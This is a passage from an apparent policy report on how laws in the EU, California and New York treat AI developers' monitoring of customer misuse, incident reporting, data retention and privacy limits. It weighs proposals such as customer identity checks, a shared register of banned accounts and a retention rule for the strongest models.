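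The Commission could still argue that some signatories must monitor patterns. The code's preamble says that appropriate safeguards will often have to match at least the state of the art. Before 2026, a developer could say that no system could monitor patterns without storing customers' text itself. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing weaken that defence. But the code also accepts other methods that work equally well, and without published detection rates it would be hard to show that screening alone works less well.

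The rules on incidents are more exact. If its model's involvement leads to a serious incident, a signatory must report it within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The final report must analyse the causes, including the inputs that led to the harm.

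The deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that doesn't look for misuse may never have anything to report. To limit this, the code tells developers to check police reports, news and social media, and to make it easy for others to report incidents. These measures help less with computer break-ins, because the victim often doesn't know which model the attacker used.

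Zero data retention (ZDR) makes it harder to analyze what caused an incident. The preamble warns that relevant information may be lost or overwritten before the developer hears of the incident. It asks developers to keep track of such information in advance, but the code has no rule on storing prompts. After an attack through a ZDR account, a developer might know the account and the dates but not what the attacker typed. The code allows such gaps because developers need only report to the best of their knowledge.

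Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their strongest models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The evaluators study the model, though, and have no right to see monitoring logs or customer traffic. For each model, the Commission's AI Office receives an unredacted report that describes the safeguards and their limitations, but the code doesn't require the report to include a detection rate for customer misuse.

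### California, New York and the White House accord

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Both apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| | EU AI Act and its code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
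| In force | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Monitoring of use | Developer chooses the method | Developer decides what its framework promises | Developer decides what its framework promises |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audit of monitoring | Not required | Not required | Not required |
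| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The European enforcement date comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the fines from the EU AI Act's *Article 101*. The penalties differ greatly for a large company. Anthropic took in about $33.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 3% of that is roughly $1 billion. At its third-quarter rate, it takes in $1 million every eight minutes. In the earlier two-developer example, a developer gained an extra $30 million a year by being lax, so a $3 million fine would not make it strict, even if it were certain to pay.

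California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. This makes voluntary promises legally binding, but it also gives developers a reason to make vague ones. A developer that left 50,000 contractors unscreened would clearly have broken a promise to run biological classifiers on all traffic, but it could argue that it had kept a promise of "appropriate monitoring".

California's reporting duty also covers much less than Europe's. It applies to a few kinds of incident, such as harm from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Changsha group that used Claude against roughly 50 organisations probably caused a serious cybersecurity breach as Europe defines it, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests harm on the scale SB 53 sets for catastrophic risk.

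In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that private bodies chosen by the state's Attorney General could certify AI models, and that certification would give developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. This would give developers a commercial reason to accept an audit, but a weak certifier could end up selling legal protection. AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state, which would make them easier to hold to account but would not require anyone to hire one.

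Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that ignores it does not break the law.

### Laws that favour keeping less

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to process personal data, and must not collect more of it or keep it longer than its purpose requires. A developer can argue that preventing misuse is a legitimate interest, but it is harder to show that this requires storing every prompt from every customer for 30 days, when nearly all of the prompts are harmless.

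In *Beyond Training*, a study of how governments could regulate AI models in use, Ansari (2026) considers it unresolved whether the GDPR and other privacy laws permit monitoring individual requests in the detail that enforcement needs. Legally, such monitoring is more like surveillance of communications than financial reporting.

In the United States, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies' access to their users' communications. De Mello Barreto lists several exceptions, including consent, the ordinary course of business and protection of the company's own rights and property. Companies usually rely on consent through a privacy policy, though lawyers often question whether a policy is enough. The case for consent looks even weaker for API traffic, because users may not know which developer receives their data. The paralegal in the earlier example may have accepted the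 terms of her contract-review tool without knowing which developer would receive the lease.

The Act also lets a company alert the authorities if it reasonably believes someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's referrals over possible violence may fit this exception. A plan to steal customer records usually wouldn't, so a developer would need another legal ground to hand over conversations about such a plan.

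Customers can have secrecy duties of their own. Germany's criminal code punishes lawyers and doctors who disclose clients' secrets without authority, although they may use outside suppliers who accept a duty of secrecy. A German law firm could let a developer process its documents under the right contract, but it would still have to ask why the developer's reviewers needed to read them.

Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks in the EU to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to state in contracts where suppliers store and process data. This helps explain why adding a new data processor creates so much work for banks. The Act also requires banks to secure the right to inspect and audit suppliers that support critical functions. A large bank could use that right to ask for tests of the software that monitors its own traffic, which could make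 the monitoring easier to check.

### The one crime that developers must report

US law treats child sexual abuse material differently from other misuse. OpenAI says it keeps flagged images even under zero data retention (ZDR) because it must report apparent abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It must then preserve what it reported for a year.

Developers have no comparable general duty to report a customer who asks for help with a pathogen or breaks into a hospital's network. They can ban the account without telling anyone. SB 53 and the RAISE Act narrow this gap only for catastrophic incidents. De Mello Barreto argues for central reporting because a banned user can move to another model and failed attempts are also useful warnings.

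Congress could extend the reporting duty to other crimes more easily than it could order developers to search for them. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, not by private companies. US appeals courts have upheld the duty to report abuse material partly because companies remain free not to look for it. If a law forced developers to search every conversation, a court might treat them as agents of the government and could then exclude evidence they had found without a warrant.

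A duty to keep records falls in between. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a law that requires banks to record their customers' identities and transactions. The court noted that the government still needed legal process to see the records, that the law covered particular kinds of transaction, and that the records had a clear connection to law enforcement. De Mello Barreto thinks a similar law for AI could be upheld, but warns that conversations with a model reveal far more than payments do. In 2018 the court gave stronger protection to records of where a mobile phone had been, partly because they reveal so much about a person's life.

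He suggests limits that would help such a law in court: automatic scans limited to defined signs of catastrophic misuse, deletion after a fixed period, no bulk transfer of unflagged conversations, and a right for users to sue over improper access. The customer-held systems already follow part of this design.

### What a regulator could require now

Ansari checked twenty technical mechanisms to see whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or AWS already had a commercial product that a rule could build on, and found one for fifteen of them. He judged seven of the fifteen to be main tools for a national regulator, because the regulator could order companies to use them directly.

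| When a regulator could require it | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Now, as a main tool | Counting tokens per request; identifying account holders and tracing requests; restricting who gets access; filtering outputs; restricting where a model runs; rate limits; suspending customers |
| Now, in a supporting role | Accounting for reasoning and cached text; tracking the region that serves a request; signing tool calls; reporting test results; logging sources; showing the model's reasoning; limiting agents' permissions; isolating their tools |
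| In roughly 2 to 3 years | Hardware proof that a model ran in a sealed area; logs of which parts of a model handled a request |
| In roughly 5 to 10 years | Mathematical proof that a stated model produced an answer; a hardware-backed certificate for each answer |
| No product and little research | Measuring energy use per request as a regulatory signal |

A rule requiring safeguards that large developers already sell would change little at those companies. It would mainly stop them from dropping a safeguard when a rival does, and bring careless competitors up to the same level.

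The rule would also have to be specific. All four companies offer output filtering, but Anthropic runs its filtering on its own servers, while OpenAI's moderation service works only if the integrator's software calls it. OpenAI could truthfully say it offered filtering even if an integrator never called the service and so got no protection from it.

The list has no separate entry for pattern monitoring, the safeguard at the centre of the retention dispute. Account tracing provides part of what pattern monitoring needs, but a regulator could require all seven main tools without requiring anyone to analyse a customer's requests together.

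A mechanism rated "available" isn't necessarily effective either. Ansari rated thirteen of the twenty mechanisms adequate against users with few resources, six against users with moderate resources, three against state-level users, and none against a state that runs a model on its own machines. These are one researcher's judgments. A second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five. The product evidence dates from May 2026, before OpenAI began its trial of Private Inference, so sealed hardware may arrive sooner than the table suggests.

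### Identity checks for every customer

Lawmakers could require developers to verify every API customer, as banks must verify account holders. Ansari regards banking as the closest precedent because banks check customers on a huge scale and regulators adjust reporting thresholds over time.

The checks are affordable. If a developer had 5 million account holders and each check cost $2, it would pay $10 million once, plus $2 for each new customer. It could lose more from people who give up during registration, but a rule for all developers would at least stop those customers from switching to a laxer one.

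Checks would raise the price of false accounts, though perhaps not by enough to stop a rich company. If a convincing false identity cost $50, replacing the nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts that Anthropic banned would cost about $250,000, or 3% of the estimated $8.5 million that Alibaba's exchanges would have brought Anthropic. The cost would be harder to bear for a lone fraudster who needed a new identity every week.

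Universal checks would also make every developer hold copies of identity documents, which would attract thieves, and would shut out people who have no accepted document. Developers would still learn nothing about an integrator's users. A better rule would require checks only above a spending limit or for access to dangerous capabilities. The limit would have to apply to the combined spending of linked accounts, or distillers would spread their requests across more accounts to stay below it.

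### A shared register of banned accounts

A register would let one developer warn the others about a customer it had banned, and it would be cheap to run. Each entry could contain scrambled identity and payment details and the reason for the ban, but no prompts. Leaving out prompts would also fit US communications law, which generally lets a company share account records with other private companies more freely than the contents of messages.

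The main drawback of developers copying each other's bans would be the harm from mistaken ones. If a developer banned 10,000 accounts and 2% of the bans were mistaken, 200 innocent customers would lose one supplier. If every developer then copied the bans, those customers would lose access to all the leading models. A small security firm could go out of business because one classifier wrongly flagged its work.

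Including accounts that are merely suspicious would be much worse. In the earlier example, seven weak signs of an attack gave odds of 1 to 457, so a register of such accounts would list 457 innocent users for each attacker. The register should contain only bans that a person has reviewed, customers should be able to appeal, and old entries should be deleted. Other developers should treat an entry as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of misuse.

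Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that jointly refuse to serve a customer may be organising an illegal boycott. A US statute protects banks from some lawsuits when they share suspicions of money laundering under agreed rules. Developers would probably want the same protection before sharing names widely.

The register would work best alongside identity checks, since without them a banned customer can return under a new name. It would also make competition a little safer, because a lax developer that took on customers others had banned could no longer claim it didn't know about the bans, but it wouldn't stop developers from competing over ZDR.

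### One retention rule for the strongest models

A common retention rule would address that competition by requiring every developer of a model above some capability level to ensure that 30 days of text remained available for pattern monitoring. Customers who disliked the rule could then no longer get ZDR on an equally strong model from a rival developer.

In the earlier comparison of 100 companies with one attack on each, Anthropic detected 32 attacks because 60 companies had moved to a rival. If a common rule left open-weight models as the only alternative and 20 companies chose them, developers would detect 64 of the attacks on the remaining 80 companies, at the same 80% detection rate.

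The rule should let customers hold the records, because this removes much of the objection to developers' staff reading them. Lawmakers would also have to require that monitoring software scans the records and that somebody tests the software. Otherwise companies could comply by storing records that nobody searches.

The strongest objection to a legal duty to store text is privacy. The duty would give developers a clearer legal basis under the GDPR for storing the text, but European courts might strike it down. In 2014 the EU's highest court annulled a law that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's calls and messages, because it interfered too broadly with privacy, even though the records didn't include what people said. A rule limited to a few models, a short period and records under the customer's control would be more likely to survive in court, but it would still require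 storing the words of people who aren't suspected of anything.

Lawmakers would also have to define which models count as the strongest. Training computation is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it goes out of date. Ansari estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by roughly a factor of three per year, so a model that needed 10²⁵ operations could be matched two years later by one that needed about 10²⁴. A regulator would do better to test what models can do. It shouldn't let developers decide which models are covered, because a company could avoid the rule by describing its new model as a small improvement.

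Open-weight models would weaken all three proposals. Attackers could use them to avoid identity checks, and banned customers could switch to them. The retention rule would also drive away the honest customers who care most about privacy, many of whom can afford to run these models on their own machines.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that users can also narrow the gap to the best closed models by running a weaker model for longer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. At the prices AISI used for its cyber tasks, a customer could use 2.5 times as many tokens on GLM-5.2 and pay about as much as for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly $15 per task. Extra tokens won't always make up the difference, but having that option limits how much inconvenience a rule can impose before customers leave.

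The retention rule could therefore end for each model once an open-weight model matches it. The European Commission's code similarly exempts developers from its security commitment for any model that is less capable than one anyone can download. Open-weight models are about four to seven months behind the frontier, so the retention rule would cover each new model for roughly half a year.
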